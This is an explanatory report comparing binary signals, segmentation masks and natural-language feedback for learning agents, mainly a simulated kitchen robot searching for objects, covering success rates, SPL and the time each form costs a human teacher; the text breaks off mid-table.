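# Choosing the form of human feedback for learning agents: yes-or-no signals, segmentation masks and natural language

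## The three forms of feedback and how they are judged

In machine learning, human feedback is a message that a person sends to a learning agent to improve what the agent does. A learning agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that gets better at a task through experience. The person can answer yes or no (a binary signal), mark a region of an image (a segmentation mask), or say something in a sentence (natural language). Many papers call these forms of feedback "modalities". They differ in how much work they take to give and how much information they convey, so anyone who builds such an agent has to choose among them.

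### A robot looking for an apple

Suppose a household robot's owner wants an apple from the kitchen. At each step, the robot has a camera image and a short list of possible moves: go forward, turn left or right, tilt the camera, or stop. The *policy* is the rule that turns the image into a move. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from start to stop.

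In reinforcement learning, the robot tries moves and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. A training algorithm then changes the policy so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to search kitchens for apples and other small objects, with a reward of +10 for success and a deduction of 0.01 for every step. Finding an apple is easy to score this way, but tidying the kitchen the way its owner likes it is not. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark that defining a valid reward can be as hard as solving the problem itself. In such cases, engineers train a second network, the *reward model*, on human judgements until it can score behaviour roughly as people would. They then train the policy on those scores.

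Suppose the robot stops in the kitchen doorway. Its camera frame shows a counter, a sink, a tomato and an apple that appears small in the upper left. The owner looks at the same frame and helps.

From a "yes", the robot learns that the apple is somewhere in the frame, but it must still work out which object is the apple and which is the tomato. A mask is a grid the size of the frame, with 1 on every apple pixel and 0 everywhere else. It gives the apple's exact position and outline, but indicates distance only indirectly, through the size of the apple's area in the mask. The sentence "The apple is far away, top left" gives an approximate position and distance.

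The information in each form of feedback can be measured in bits. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) count a choice among *n* options as log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a recommendation among eight actions carries three. Zhang and colleagues built their sentences from a template with two distances and nine positions in the frame, which gives 18 combinations, or a little over four bits, leaving aside the colour and name of the object. A mask on a frame of 300 by 300 pixels could in principle carry 90,000 bits, one per pixel, but the real figure is far lower because apples are compact blobs. Feedback with more bits is not necessarily more useful, since a robot that only has to decide which way to turn has little use for the outline of an apple.

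### Stating a fact and passing judgement

The owner's "yes" was *informative* feedback because it stated a fact about the world, that the apple was in view. If the owner had said "yes" after the robot turned left, meaning that the turn was a good one, it would have been *evaluative* feedback, a judgement of what the agent did. Any of the three forms can be informative or evaluative.

| Form | Informative use | Evaluative use |
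|---|---|---|
| Binary signal | "Yes", the apple is in view | "Yes", that was a good turn |
| Segmentation mask | 1s on the apple | 1s on the glass the robot knocked over |
| Natural language | "The apple is far away, top left" | "You turned too early" |

Papers use the word "feedback" for both columns, which makes their main results easy to misread. For example, a finding that binary feedback works poorly for stating where an apple is does not directly apply to binary feedback used as praise.

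Papers also label feedback differently. Bignold and colleagues count suggested actions ("turn left now") as informative advice. Metz and colleagues separate such instructions from descriptions. Telling a robot to use a different cleaner is an instruction, while telling it that wooden surfaces always need a special cleaner is a description. Counting only facts about the world as information is more useful for judging what a mask or a sentence adds to a yes. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) classes yes-or-no feedback as critique of the last action and pointing at an object as guidance. The forms themselves don't require this grouping, which reflects how researchers have mostly used them.

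"Segment feedback" is even easier to misread, because in reinforcement learning a segment is often a stretch of time. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, cut each episode into equal stretches and give the agent one signal at the end of each, such as a thumbs up or down for passing through an intersection and another for parking. In this report's terms, a thumbs up or down is a binary, evaluative signal, and nobody marks an image. With this signal, shorter stretches speed up learning a great deal, because the total reward over a long stretch can be so far from zero that the answer is almost always the same, whatever the agent did at any one step. When the agent receives the (noisy) total itself, shorter stretches hardly help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*,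 proved the same contrast for problems with far more possible situations. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, use "segment-level" in a third sense, for feedback on part of an agent's output, such as a paragraph or a block of code.

### Where feedback enters the learner

A message can enter as an **input to the policy**, alongside the camera image. Zhang and colleagues encode yes as 1, no as 0 and the absence of a question as −1. Their mask enters as an extra image, and the language model RoBERTa converts the sentence into a list of numbers. The policy has to learn what these inputs mean through reward, for example that a 1 goes with an apple in the picture. The drawback is that a person or program must still supply the messages once the robot is at work. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026), an image encoder for robot manipulation, uses masks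 in this way and gets them from a separate mask-generating program. The masks mark the relevant objects, and every pixel of the image stays available to the policy.

Feedback can also serve as a **reward or training label**. In TAMER, a framework that Bignold and colleagues describe, a person watches the agent and gives a yes or no to its actions, and each answer acts as an additional reward. In preference learning, the person says which of two clips of behaviour is better, and a reward model learns from the answers. Sentences can also be converted into rewards or labels. The simplest method that Metz and colleagues mention is a sentiment classifier, which turns a remark into −1, 0 or +1. This loses detail, because "you turned too early" and "you knocked over the glass" both become −1. The advantage of using feedback as a reward or label is that the person is not needed after training ends.

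The remaining route is to **constrain what the policy attends to**. Suppose every training kitchen keeps its apples next to a blue bowl. The robot may learn to look for blue bowls, a *spurious cue*, which is a feature that happens to accompany good behaviour in training but is not what the person cares about. Marking the apple can break the link. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), annotators select the relevant objects in the first frame of a video and software tracks them through the rest. A network trained on the result learns to highlight relevant objects and suppress distractors. These masks hold graded values between 0 and 1, so they are a softer version of the segmentation mask. EXPAND, the algorithm in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), takes a good-or-bad judgement together with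 a human explanation and uses the explanation to decide how to alter copies of the training images, so one act of feedback enters training in two places.

These three routes are a simplification. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also describe systems in which the person steers exploration directly by pointing at an object on the screen, and the agent tries moves that lead towards it. The agent needs a model of its surroundings to work out these moves.

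### The yardsticks

*User cost* is the time, attention and effort a person spends giving feedback. Metz and colleagues also include the knowledge a task demands, since even a short answer has a high user cost if only an expert can give it. *Learning performance* is how well the agent does its task after a given amount of feedback. *Robustness* is how well that performance holds when feedback is noisy, misleading or missing, or when the setting changes.

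A form can do well on one of these and badly on another. In their survey, Zou and colleagues describe evaluative feedback as easy to collect but unspecific, and direct corrections as highly informative but laborious. The unit of comparison also matters, because a hundred masks probably take much longer to provide than a hundred yes-or-no answers, though the number of messages is the same.

For robots that search or navigate, performance usually means two numbers. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task. *SPL*, success weighted by path length, comes from Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, and discounts each success by the length of the detour:

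$$\text{SPL} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} \min(1,\ \ell_i / p_i) & \text{if episode } i \text{ succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Here *N* is the number of episodes, *sᵢ* is the score of episode *i*, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest route and *pᵢ* is the length of the route the agent took. If the apple is 4 metres away in the first episode and the robot travels 5 metres to reach it, the term for that episode is 4/5 = 0.8. In the second episode the apple is 6 metres away and the robot stops in front of the tomato, so the term is 0. The success rate is 50% and the SPL is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. If a well-timed "top left" had brought the robot to the second apple in 8 metres, the second term would have been 6/8 = 0.75, the success rate 100% and the SPL 0.775.

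The success rate depends on a distance threshold, which is 1 metre for Zhang and colleagues and typically 3 metres according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL across datasets whose shortest routes differ much in length, because the same detour lowers SPL less on a longer route. For feedback, a more serious problem is that SPL does not measure the burden on the user. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL does not penalise actions that leave the path length unchanged, such as pausing. Asking a question is also such an action, so a robot that asks at every step can score the same SPL as one that asks once.

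### Why the teacher is usually a program

Most of the evidence on forms of feedback comes from *simulated teachers*, programs that give feedback in place of a person, mainly because people would take too long. Each training run in *Good Time to Ask* lasted 10 million steps. If the robot asked for help once every hundred steps, a person would have to give 100,000 answers, which would take about 139 hours at five seconds each. A program can produce the yes-or-no answer, the mask or the sentence at once and without error because the simulator already holds the position of every object. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), who introduced the preference-learning benchmark *B-Pref*, add that researchers can measure exactly how well the agent ends up doing when the teacher's answers come from a known reward.

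Such experiments do not measure user effort, because a program produces the masks and other feedback. They also leave out human error unless researchers add it. Zhang and colleagues call their own perfect feedback unrealistic. Lee and colleagues start with a simulated teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, then alter it in five ways, one at a time. The altered teachers choose partly at random, give the wrong answer one time in ten, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, call near-ties equal, or give extra weight to the end of the clip. These are sensible guesses about how people behave. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds errors that depend on what the behaviour looks like, and leaves it to future user studies to measure how often non-experts make them.

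Human and scripted teachers disagree when researchers compare them directly. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a maze task in which the human teacher gave the correct label by considering the direction of travel, which the scripted teacher missed. Some of the older methods tested in that paper also did better with scripted teachers than with human ones on easy tasks. But in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with the scripted teacher than with the human one. Simulated results therefore can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount.

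For natural language, a large language model now often stands in for the user. The best available tests of this practice concern software assistants more than robots. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative and too positive, and made the agent look more successful than it was with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users overestimated the agent on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), the same assistant finished between 2.2% and 28.9% of simulated cooking episodes in time, depending on which model played the user.

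Checking the simulated user first is sound advice, but existing checks miss many faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, and three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six. Simulated users told to approve broken work even got better combined scores. The team's own checks caught all ten kinds.

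## One navigation agent tested with all three forms

*Good Time to Ask* appears to be the only published experiment that gave the same navigation agent a binary signal, a segmentation mask and a sentence. A program provided all the feedback. The first version, from June 2022, concentrated on masks. *Robustness of Utilizing Feedback in Embodied Visual Navigation*, a short version that the same team released in March 2023, still listed other forms of feedback as future work. The team added the comparison of the three forms when it revised the long paper that May. The agent is weak by the standards of late 2026, finding its target in about one in five test episodes without help. The gaps between the forms deserve more attention than the success rates.

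### The search task

Zhang and colleagues used AI2-THOR, a simulator of photorealistic indoor scenes. At the start of each episode, the simulator sets a target object, places the objects at random and puts the robot at the kitchen's fixed starting point. The kitchen holds exactly one object of the target's type. The robot can turn left or right by 90°, tilt its camera up or down by 30°, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. It has 500 steps to stop within a metre of the target with the target in view, and it fails if it stops anywhere else.

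At each step, the policy receives a colour image, a depth image and the name of the target. A recurrent network combines these inputs with its memory of earlier steps. A small network then uses the output to pick the action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy on the reward.

Besides its six movements, the robot has a seventh action, asking for help. When it asks, it stays in place for one step and always asks the same question, whether the target object is in view. The policy receives the answer only at that step, and afterwards the robot has only what its recurrent memory retained. To get a current mask after moving, it must ask again.

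Each question takes 0.01 off the robot's reward, as any other step does, while success adds 10 points. A question also delays success, and the training algorithm counts a reward that arrives one step later as worth 1% less, which takes at most 0.1 off the 10 points. A question is therefore worth asking if it raises the chance of success by a little over one percentage point. The reward doesn't account for the teacher's time. In *Ask4Help*, by contrast, Singh, Weihs and colleagues start from the concern that too many requests are a burden, or annoying if the expert is a person. They train a separate policy that decides when to request help and can adapt to a user's preferences after training.

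The robot trained in ten kitchens on apples, bowls, potatoes, soap bottles and dish sponges. Five other kitchens and two other objects, cups and bread, appeared only in tests. This gives four test settings, from a known object in a known kitchen to a new object in a new kitchen. Every result for "new objects" is therefore based on cups and bread, and every result for "new kitchens" on five rooms with one starting point each.

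### Three answers to the same question

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each form of feedback, and a baseline policy that could not ask. Switching an agent from masks to sentences would therefore mean training it again. The team suggests interchangeable encoders, which would avoid this, as future work.

The policy receives the binary answer as 1, 0 or −1, the mask as an extra image and the sentence as numbers from RoBERTa. The mask is blank when the target is out of view. The sentence follows one of three templates. If the robot has not asked, the sentence only names the target. If the robot has asked and the target is in view, the sentence gives the target's colour, name, distance and position. If the robot has asked and the target is out of view, the sentence is a statement that the target, such as an apple, is not in the frame.

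The binary answer gives the robot only what it asked for. The mask and the sentence also give a position, and the sentence adds the colour, which the mask does not contain. With the sentence, a robot that has never searched for a cup could still head for the white object at the top left. The word "close" is also directly relevant to deciding when to stop, which the robot must do within a metre of the target. With a mask, the robot has to work out the distance, for example from the depth image at the marked pixels.

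The experiment therefore varies form and content together. "Yes, it is in the picture" would also be a natural-language answer, but there is little reason to expect it to help more than a 1. Several yes-or-no questions about position could carry as much information as the templated sentence. The results below are for a bare yes, an exact outline and a short description, and may not apply to other answers.

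### Success rates and routes

The two tables give success rate and SPL in per cent. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the plain average of the four settings. The robot given noisy masks had trained on clean ones.

**Success rate (%)**

| Feedback | Known kitchen, known object | Known kitchen, new object | New kitchen, known object | New kitchen, new object | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
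| None | 35.2 | 13.0 | 18.6 | 11.9 | 19.7 |
| Binary signal | 32.8 | 18.4 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 24.3 |
| Mask | 70.9 | 37.0 | 71.4 | 26.3 | 51.4 |
| Noisy mask | 58.8 | 20.0 | 59.0 | 18.2 | 39.0 |
| Language | 74.3 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 42.6 | 58.0 |

**SPL (%)**

| Feedback | Known kitchen, known object | Known kitchen, new object | New kitchen, known object | New kitchen, new object | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
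| None | 24.1 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Binary signal | 22.3 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| Mask | 46.4 | 24.2 | 39.7 | 17.2 | 31.9 |
| Noisy mask | 36.1 | 12.2 | 33.0 | 10.5 | 23.0 |
| Language | 43.5 | 29.8 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 31.3 |

Yes-or-no answers that were always truthful raised mean success by less than five percentage points and slightly lowered mean SPL. In the familiar setting, the robot did a little worse with these answers than without them. The largest gain in success came with a new object in a new kitchen, where the rate rose from 11.9% to 22.4%, though SPL fell.

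Dividing SPL by the success rate helps to explain this. The result measures how direct the successful episodes were on average, as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the robot took. With a new object in a new kitchen, directness is 65% for the robot without feedback (7.7/11.9) and only 27% for the robot with binary answers (6.1/22.4). The robot with binary answers found more objects, but took very long detours. Perhaps the "yes" kept it searching in the right part of the kitchen without indicating which way to go.

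Masks and sentences both did far better than yes-or-no signals, and which of the two did better depended on whether the objects or the kitchen were new. Sentences led by 14.8 points for new objects in known kitchens and by 16.3 points when both were new. Masks led by 8.2 points for known objects in new kitchens. The robot with masks did as well in new kitchens as in those it had trained in (71.4% against 70.9%), but its success rate fell by almost half with new objects.

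An exact outline loses much of its value when the object is a cup, possibly because the robot had learned to judge distance from the size of the marked area, though the experiment does not test this. That method works for potatoes and apples, but a loaf of bread is larger and would seem nearer than it is. The sentence states the distance directly. The colour may also have helped, and so may RoBERTa, whose training text already included the words "cup" and "bread". These explanations can't be separated because the types of feedback differ in both form and content.

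The robot took shorter routes to its target with masks than with sentences. Directness is 65% for masks and 59% for sentences in the familiar setting, and it is also higher for masks in the other three settings. This is why the two forms have nearly the same mean SPL even though sentences have the higher mean success rate. Selection may explain part of the difference in directness, because the robot with sentences also completed episodes that the robot with masks failed, and these may have needed more searching.

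Each kitchen had 100 test episodes, so a success rate for the new kitchens rests on 500 episodes, and chance in the episodes alone shifts it by about two points. Most of the gaps between masks and sentences are well beyond that, but the 3.4-point gap in the familiar setting is not. Variation between training runs is a greater worry. Two runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm that differ only in their random starting values can end up many points apart, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much their results vary from run to run. The binary row may show such noise, since the robot found new objects more often in new kitchens than in known ones. The gap between binary answers and the two richer forms is large enough to remain despite a good deal of this variation, but the gap between masks and sentences and the small gain from binary answers might not be.

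### The losses in common units

Zhang and colleagues write that, compared with clean masks, binary feedback lowers the success rate by 46.4% on average, noisy masks lower it by 12.4%, and language differs by 10.7%. These three figures are in different units, so they don't show that binary feedback lowers success nearly four times as much as noisy masks do.

The figure for binary feedback is a relative loss: for each setting, the loss as a share of what the robot achieved with clean masks. In the order of the table's columns:

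$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{38.1}{70.9} + \frac{18.6}{37.0} + \frac{47.7}{71.4} + \frac{3.9}{26.3}\right) = \frac{53.7\% + 50.3\% + 66.8\% + 14.8\%}{4} = 46.4\%$$

The same losses in percentage points come to (38.1 + 18.6 + 47.7 + 3.9)/4 = 27.1.

The figure for noisy masks is already in percentage points: (12.1 + 17.0 + 12.4 + 8.1)/4 = 12.4. As a relative loss it is

$$\frac{17.1\% + 45.9\% + 17.4\% + 30.8\%}{4} = 27.8\%$$

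The 10.7% for language is also in percentage points, but it treats every difference as positive, including the one setting where sentences did worse as well as the three where they did better. If the loss is counted as negative, sentences come out 6.6 points ahead.

| Change from clean masks | Success, points | Success, relative | SPL, points | SPL, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary signal | −27.1 | −46.4% | −20.7 | −66.4% |
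| Noisy mask | −12.4 | −27.8% | −8.9 | −31.9% |
| Language | +6.6 | +23.8% | −0.6 | +5.9% |

Yes-or-no feedback therefore loses about twice as many points as a rough mask, but less than twice as much in relative terms. Points are safer to use here than averages of relative changes, as the last row shows. For SPL, language is slightly behind masks in points but clearly ahead in relative terms, on the same data. The relative average gives most weight to the settings where masks did badly, because a gain of 5.8 points is a third of 17.2, while a loss of 10.8 points is only about a quarter of 39.7.

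### Rough masks

To imitate careless marking, Zhang and colleagues shrank the masks by a random factor, to as little as 60% of their original size, and moved the edges by up to five pixels. Five pixels can be a large error, because a small object on the far side of a kitchen may be only a few pixels wide. Shrinking a mask also makes the object look farther away.

With rough masks, the robot's success rate fell by about 12 points for known objects, in both known and new kitchens. For a new object in a known kitchen, it fell by 17 points to 20.0%, close to the 18.4% of the robot with binary answers. For a new object in a new kitchen, the robot with rough masks did worse than the one with binary answers (18.2% against 22.4%). Rough masks of new objects therefore helped about as much as correct yes-or-no answers. On average, though, rough masks were still almost 15 points better than binary answers.

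This robot was trained only with accurate masks. A robot trained with distorted masks would probably have learned to rely less on their exact size, so the loss of 12.4 points is weak evidence of how well masks could tolerate noise with suitable training. It also doesn't show that masks are more fragile than the other forms, because the binary answers and the sentences were perfect in every test. A teacher who answers "no" when the apple is in view, or mixes up left and right, could hurt performance as much or more. Later experiments test wrong answers more widely.

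### When the teacher is absent

A robot that can ask for help may come to depend on it. Zhang and colleagues took the robot that had trained with masks and a teacher always present, and tested it without the teacher. It succeeded in 5% of test episodes. The baseline robot, which had never received help, did better, succeeding in at least 11.9% of episodes in every setting.

The reward probably explains this, because the robot could always get a mask for a 0.01-point penalty and so had no need to learn what an apple looks like. It may also have learned that a blank mask means "look elsewhere". If so, it might not be able to tell a silent teacher from one who keeps reporting that the target is out of view.

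The fix was to have the teacher present in only some training episodes, 25% in one version and 75% in another. The robot also received a signal indicating whether the teacher was present. The mean success rates over the four settings are as follows.

| Training | Teacher present in test (%) | Teacher absent in test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never any feedback | – | 19.7 |
| Teacher in 25% of episodes | 30.3 | 21.2 |
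| Teacher in 75% of episodes | 38.9 | 19.3 |
| Teacher in every episode | 51.4 | about 5 |

When nobody answered, both part-time versions brought the robot back to the level of the baseline. In the worst case, a new object in a new kitchen, they were up to 5.2 points below it. But when the teacher was there, the robot with the 75% teacher scored 12.5 points lower than the robot that had always had help, and the robot with the 25% teacher scored about 21 points lower.

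These losses are very uneven. In the familiar setting, the 75% robot did slightly better than the robot with the full-time teacher (72.1% against 70.9%). The paper's remark that part-time training lowers success by at least 7.7 points is true only of the 25% robot. But with a new object in a new kitchen, the 75% robot succeeded in only 8.6% of episodes with the teacher present, fewer than a robot that had never had a teacher. So part-time training helped the robot cope when the teacher was silent, but did not teach it to use masks on unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms.

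The table can also be used to estimate which robot would do best with a given amount of help. If the teacher is present in a share *q* of the robot's working episodes, the expected success rate is about 5 + 46.4*q* for the robot with the full-time teacher, 19.3 + 19.6*q* for the 75% robot and 21.2 + 9.0*q* for the 25% robot. The robot with the full-time teacher is best if *q* is above roughly 53%, the 25% robot if *q* is below roughly 18%, and the 75% robot in between. Another training run would shift these thresholds. Still, training with a constant teacher is the best choice only if help is available at least about half the time, which is more than many owners would offer.

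An earlier version of *Good Time to Ask* incorrectly reports an SPL of 18.5% for the 25% robot on new objects without a teacher. The robot's success rate in that test is 13.3%, and SPL cannot exceed the success rate because each episode counts for at most one success. The revised version reports an SPL of 8.5%.

Zhang and colleagues removed the teacher only from robots that had learned with masks, not from those that had learned with binary answers or sentences. A robot that gets little from its teacher may lose less when the teacher is removed, which would make the binary signal look better on this test, but nobody has measured this.

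### How often the robot asked

With a full-time teacher, about 35% of the robot's actions were questions. The share was 42% when it searched new kitchens for known objects. It almost never asked twice in a row, so it could ask at most about every other action. At the 35% rate, the 10 million steps of training would require about 3.5 million answers. At five seconds per answer, that is nearly 5,000 hours of a person's time.

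To judge whether the questions were worth asking, Zhang and colleagues estimated how uncertain the robot should be about the target's position. Every position where the object could be starts with a likelihood of 1. As the robot gathers evidence the likelihoods fall, and the uncertainty λ is their sum minus the largest of them:

$$\lambda = \sum_{p} \Phi_p - \max_{p} \Phi_p$$

where Φₚ is the likelihood of position *p*. If only one position is left, λ is 0.

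Without the teacher, the agent trusts its camera only at short range. If the target is not in view, the agent sets the value of positions within 1 metre to 0, leaves those beyond 2 metres unchanged, and lowers those in between by an amount that shrinks with distance. An answer from the teacher clears the whole frame at any distance.

In a kitchen with 100 possible positions, for example, λ starts at 99. The robot looks at 30 of them and does not find the target. The ten positions within a metre fall to 0, the ten at 1.5 metres fall to 0.5, and the ten beyond 2 metres stay at 1, which brings λ down to 84. The robot then asks and learns that the target is out of view, so all 30 positions go to 0 and λ drops by another 15, to 69. A second question from the same spot would not reduce λ any further.

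The team therefore defined three kinds of poor question. A *consecutive* question immediately follows another, so nothing can have changed in between. A *vapid* question is asked when λ is already below 10% of its starting value. A *statistically insignificant* question lowers λ by less than 2 units, about a tenth of the average reduction per action in the baseline. A question can be of all three kinds at once. The table shows averages across the four test settings, with the teacher present.

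| Training with masks | Questions, % of all actions | Consecutive, % of questions | Vapid, % of questions | Insignificant, % of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher in every episode | 34.8 | 0.3 | 65.6 | 82.4 |
| Teacher in 75% of episodes | 21.1 | 5.4 | 70.9 | 86.1 |
| Teacher in 25% of episodes | 14.6 | 12.0 | 84.7 | 89.0 |

By the team's own measure, about two thirds of the questions from the most successful robot came when it should already have had a rough location for the target, and more than four fifths gave it almost no new information. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the measure, which assumes a perfect memory, so that uncertainty can only fall, whereas a real recurrent network forgets. Their objection is a good one, and it is stronger because a mask lasts for only one step, so a robot on its way to an apple has to keep asking to have the apple marked. Two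 looks at the target from 1.5 metres bring λ to 0, and after that every question is vapid by definition, even if the robot still needs guidance for the last half metre.

However, answering takes a person just as long whether the robot asks because it did not retain earlier information or because it is lost. Many of these questions might have been unnecessary if the robot had kept the last mask and a record of where it had been standing. This can be fixed in the robot's design without changing the form of feedback.

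The robots with part-time teachers asked fewer questions, and on average a larger share of their questions were poor, though the reverse was true in some settings. The team takes this as a sign that the robot with the full-time teacher had learned to use its questions well, which fits with how rarely it repeated one. The robot with the 25% teacher had far less practice, and one in eight of its questions directly repeated the previous one.

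Zhang and colleagues call binary feedback less burdensome and more convenient for the user. The burden on a person is the number of questions multiplied by the effort per answer. They report an ask rate for masks but not for binary answers or sentences, and they did not time anyone answering. The robot quite possibly asked more often with binary answers because each answer gave it less information. The uncertainty measure, as it stands, cannot supply the missing ask rate for binary answers, since it assumes that an answer singles out the target among all the positions in view, which a "yes" cannot do. The next section covers what is known about the time per answer.

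### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, no later study seems to have repeated the comparison with all three forms. The closest, *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave one robot answers in sentences and in yes or no, but no masks. The task is harder than finding any apple because the robot is told to "search for the chair" and has to find the particular chair the user has in mind. It can ask what the object looks like, which way to go, or whether it has found the right one. A simulated user answers the first two questions in a sentence and the third with yes or no.

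| Questions the robot could ask | Success rate (%) | SPL (%) | Questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| One about appearance | 20.6 | 10.4 | 1.00 |
| One about appearance, up to three about the route | 22.6 | 12.8 | 2.67 |
| One about appearance, up to three yes-or-no | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.84 |
| One of each kind | 22.0 | 13.0 | 2.14 |
| One about appearance, no limit on the others | 25.4 | 14.2 | 4.58 |

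A single description nearly doubled the success rate, but adding yes-or-no confirmations to it made the robot perform slightly worse. Cao and colleagues explain that confirming a candidate is useful only once the search has found plausible ones. The rule for answering may also have hurt performance. The simulated user answers "yes" if the target is in view and within 3 metres, and the robot then marks the candidate it was asking about as confirmed. If two chairs stand side by side, a truthful "yes" can confirm the wrong one.

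The drop from 20.6% to 17.4% is 16 episodes out of 500, which could be chance, and the gain from route questions is even smaller. The drop therefore doesn't show that yes-or-no answers do harm. In both experiments, a truthful yes about the contents of the camera frame added little or nothing, while a short description added a lot. But the descriptions also contained more information, which is a weakness of both experiments.

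The same pattern appears outside navigation. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2024) tests ready-made vision-language models, instead of a learning agent, on naming what an image region shows. Error-free binary feedback on their first answers improved accuracy by up to 5.18 points, while a sentence containing the correct label improved it by up to 61.06 points. Since that sentence states the answer, it is surprising that the models still did not reach 100%.

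Most recent work uses a single form of feedback, chosen at the start. The method in *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026) uses only binary signals, as judgements of the robot's actions. After an episode ends, a simulated teacher marks selected actions as good if they brought the robot closer to its goal.

Natural language is the dominant form of feedback when a large language model does the navigating. *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the navigator and, in a separate session, as the guide that answers its questions. The guide has access to the shortest path to the target and replies with directions and landmarks. The navigator found its target in all 200 episodes of two object-search tests. It asked an average of 1.87 questions per episode across these tests and two others that involved following written directions, whereas the robot in *Good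 Time to Ask* used every third action to ask a question.

Such a navigator also needs less help. On 100 tasks with written directions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 86% without asking questions and 100% when it could ask them, and SPL rose from 63.7% to 82.2%. With only 14 points of success left to gain, even perfect feedback could not produce a gap as large as the 27 points between masks and binary answers in the simulated kitchens. Differences between forms would have to show up in route length or the number of questions. Sheng and colleagues tested only sentences, so nobody knows whether a mask or a well-timed yes would have helped this navigator as much.

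## What each form costs the person giving it

When the robot in the kitchen asks whether the apple is in view, its owner has to stop cooking, look at the camera frame, decide on an answer, and then press a key, draw or speak. The owner may also have to wait for the next question, and at some point had to learn how the system works. In seconds, the total cost *C* is

$$C = N\,(t_{\text{look}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{express}}) + I + S$$

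where *N* is the number of requests, the three times in brackets are those for a single request, *I* is the time lost to interruptions and waiting, and *S* is the one-off cost of training the person and setting up the system. The form of feedback mainly changes the time to express an answer, though it may also change *N*.

The formula simplifies by assigning the same effort to every answer. Metz and colleagues list exhaustion among the conditions that shape feedback, so a person's hundredth answer may well take longer than the tenth, or be worse.

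### Looking, deciding and waiting

Someone who is already looking at an object can often add detail about it in little extra time. In *What's the Point* (2015), crowd workers labelled photographs that could contain any of 20 kinds of object. Answering yes or no for all 20 takes about 20 seconds per image. Also clicking on one example of each kind they find brings the total to 22.1 seconds, about 10% more. Adding the clicks raised the overlap score of a network that learned to outline objects from 32.2% to 42.7%. This score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the area that either covers.

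Feedback on a robot's behaviour should work the same way. Watching a ten-second clip and then pressing "no" would take the owner about 11 seconds. Also clicking on the glass that the robot knocked over would bring the total to 13 to 14 seconds.

Hand-drawn masks are too slow to benefit much from this. In *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation*, Cheng, Parkhi and Kirillov (2021) examined the time records of COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. Finding and naming the objects took 43.2 seconds per object, summed over the eight workers who went through each image. Drawing an outline then took another 79.2 seconds, while drawing a box takes 7. An outline therefore takes eleven times as long as a box to draw, or 2.4 times as long when the time spent finding and naming the object is included.

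Deciding on the answer can also take most of the time. For *SAM 3* (2025), annotators checked photographs for particular foods and drinks. A "no" takes a single keystroke, but when the item was absent, annotators working without help needed 71 seconds on average to establish this, partly because they often had to find out what the item looked like. An owner who knows what is in the kitchen avoids most of this work, but a hired annotator may not.

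People giving feedback also spend time waiting, which is easy to overlook. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each pair of clips for people to compare, and several of them complained. People may also have to wait while the robot trains between rounds of feedback. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), this training raised the average time with two of the learning methods to more than 15 minutes. A faster way of answering would not have helped much in either case.

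### Measured times

Most of the timings below come from crowd workers or hired annotators, who do the same small task hundreds of times in a row. An owner who is interrupted while cooking is probably slower. The timings for sentences are assumptions, based on typing or speaking the seven words of "The apple is far away, top left" at common rates.

| What the person does | Seconds | Date and origin |
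|---|---|---|
| Says whether a given point is on the object | 0.9 | 2021, Cheng and colleagues |
| Answers yes or no about one kind of object | 1 | 2015, *What's the Point* |
| Clicks on an object | 2.4 | 2015, *What's the Point* |
| Draws a box by clicking on the object's four outermost points | 7 | 2017, cited by Cheng and colleagues |
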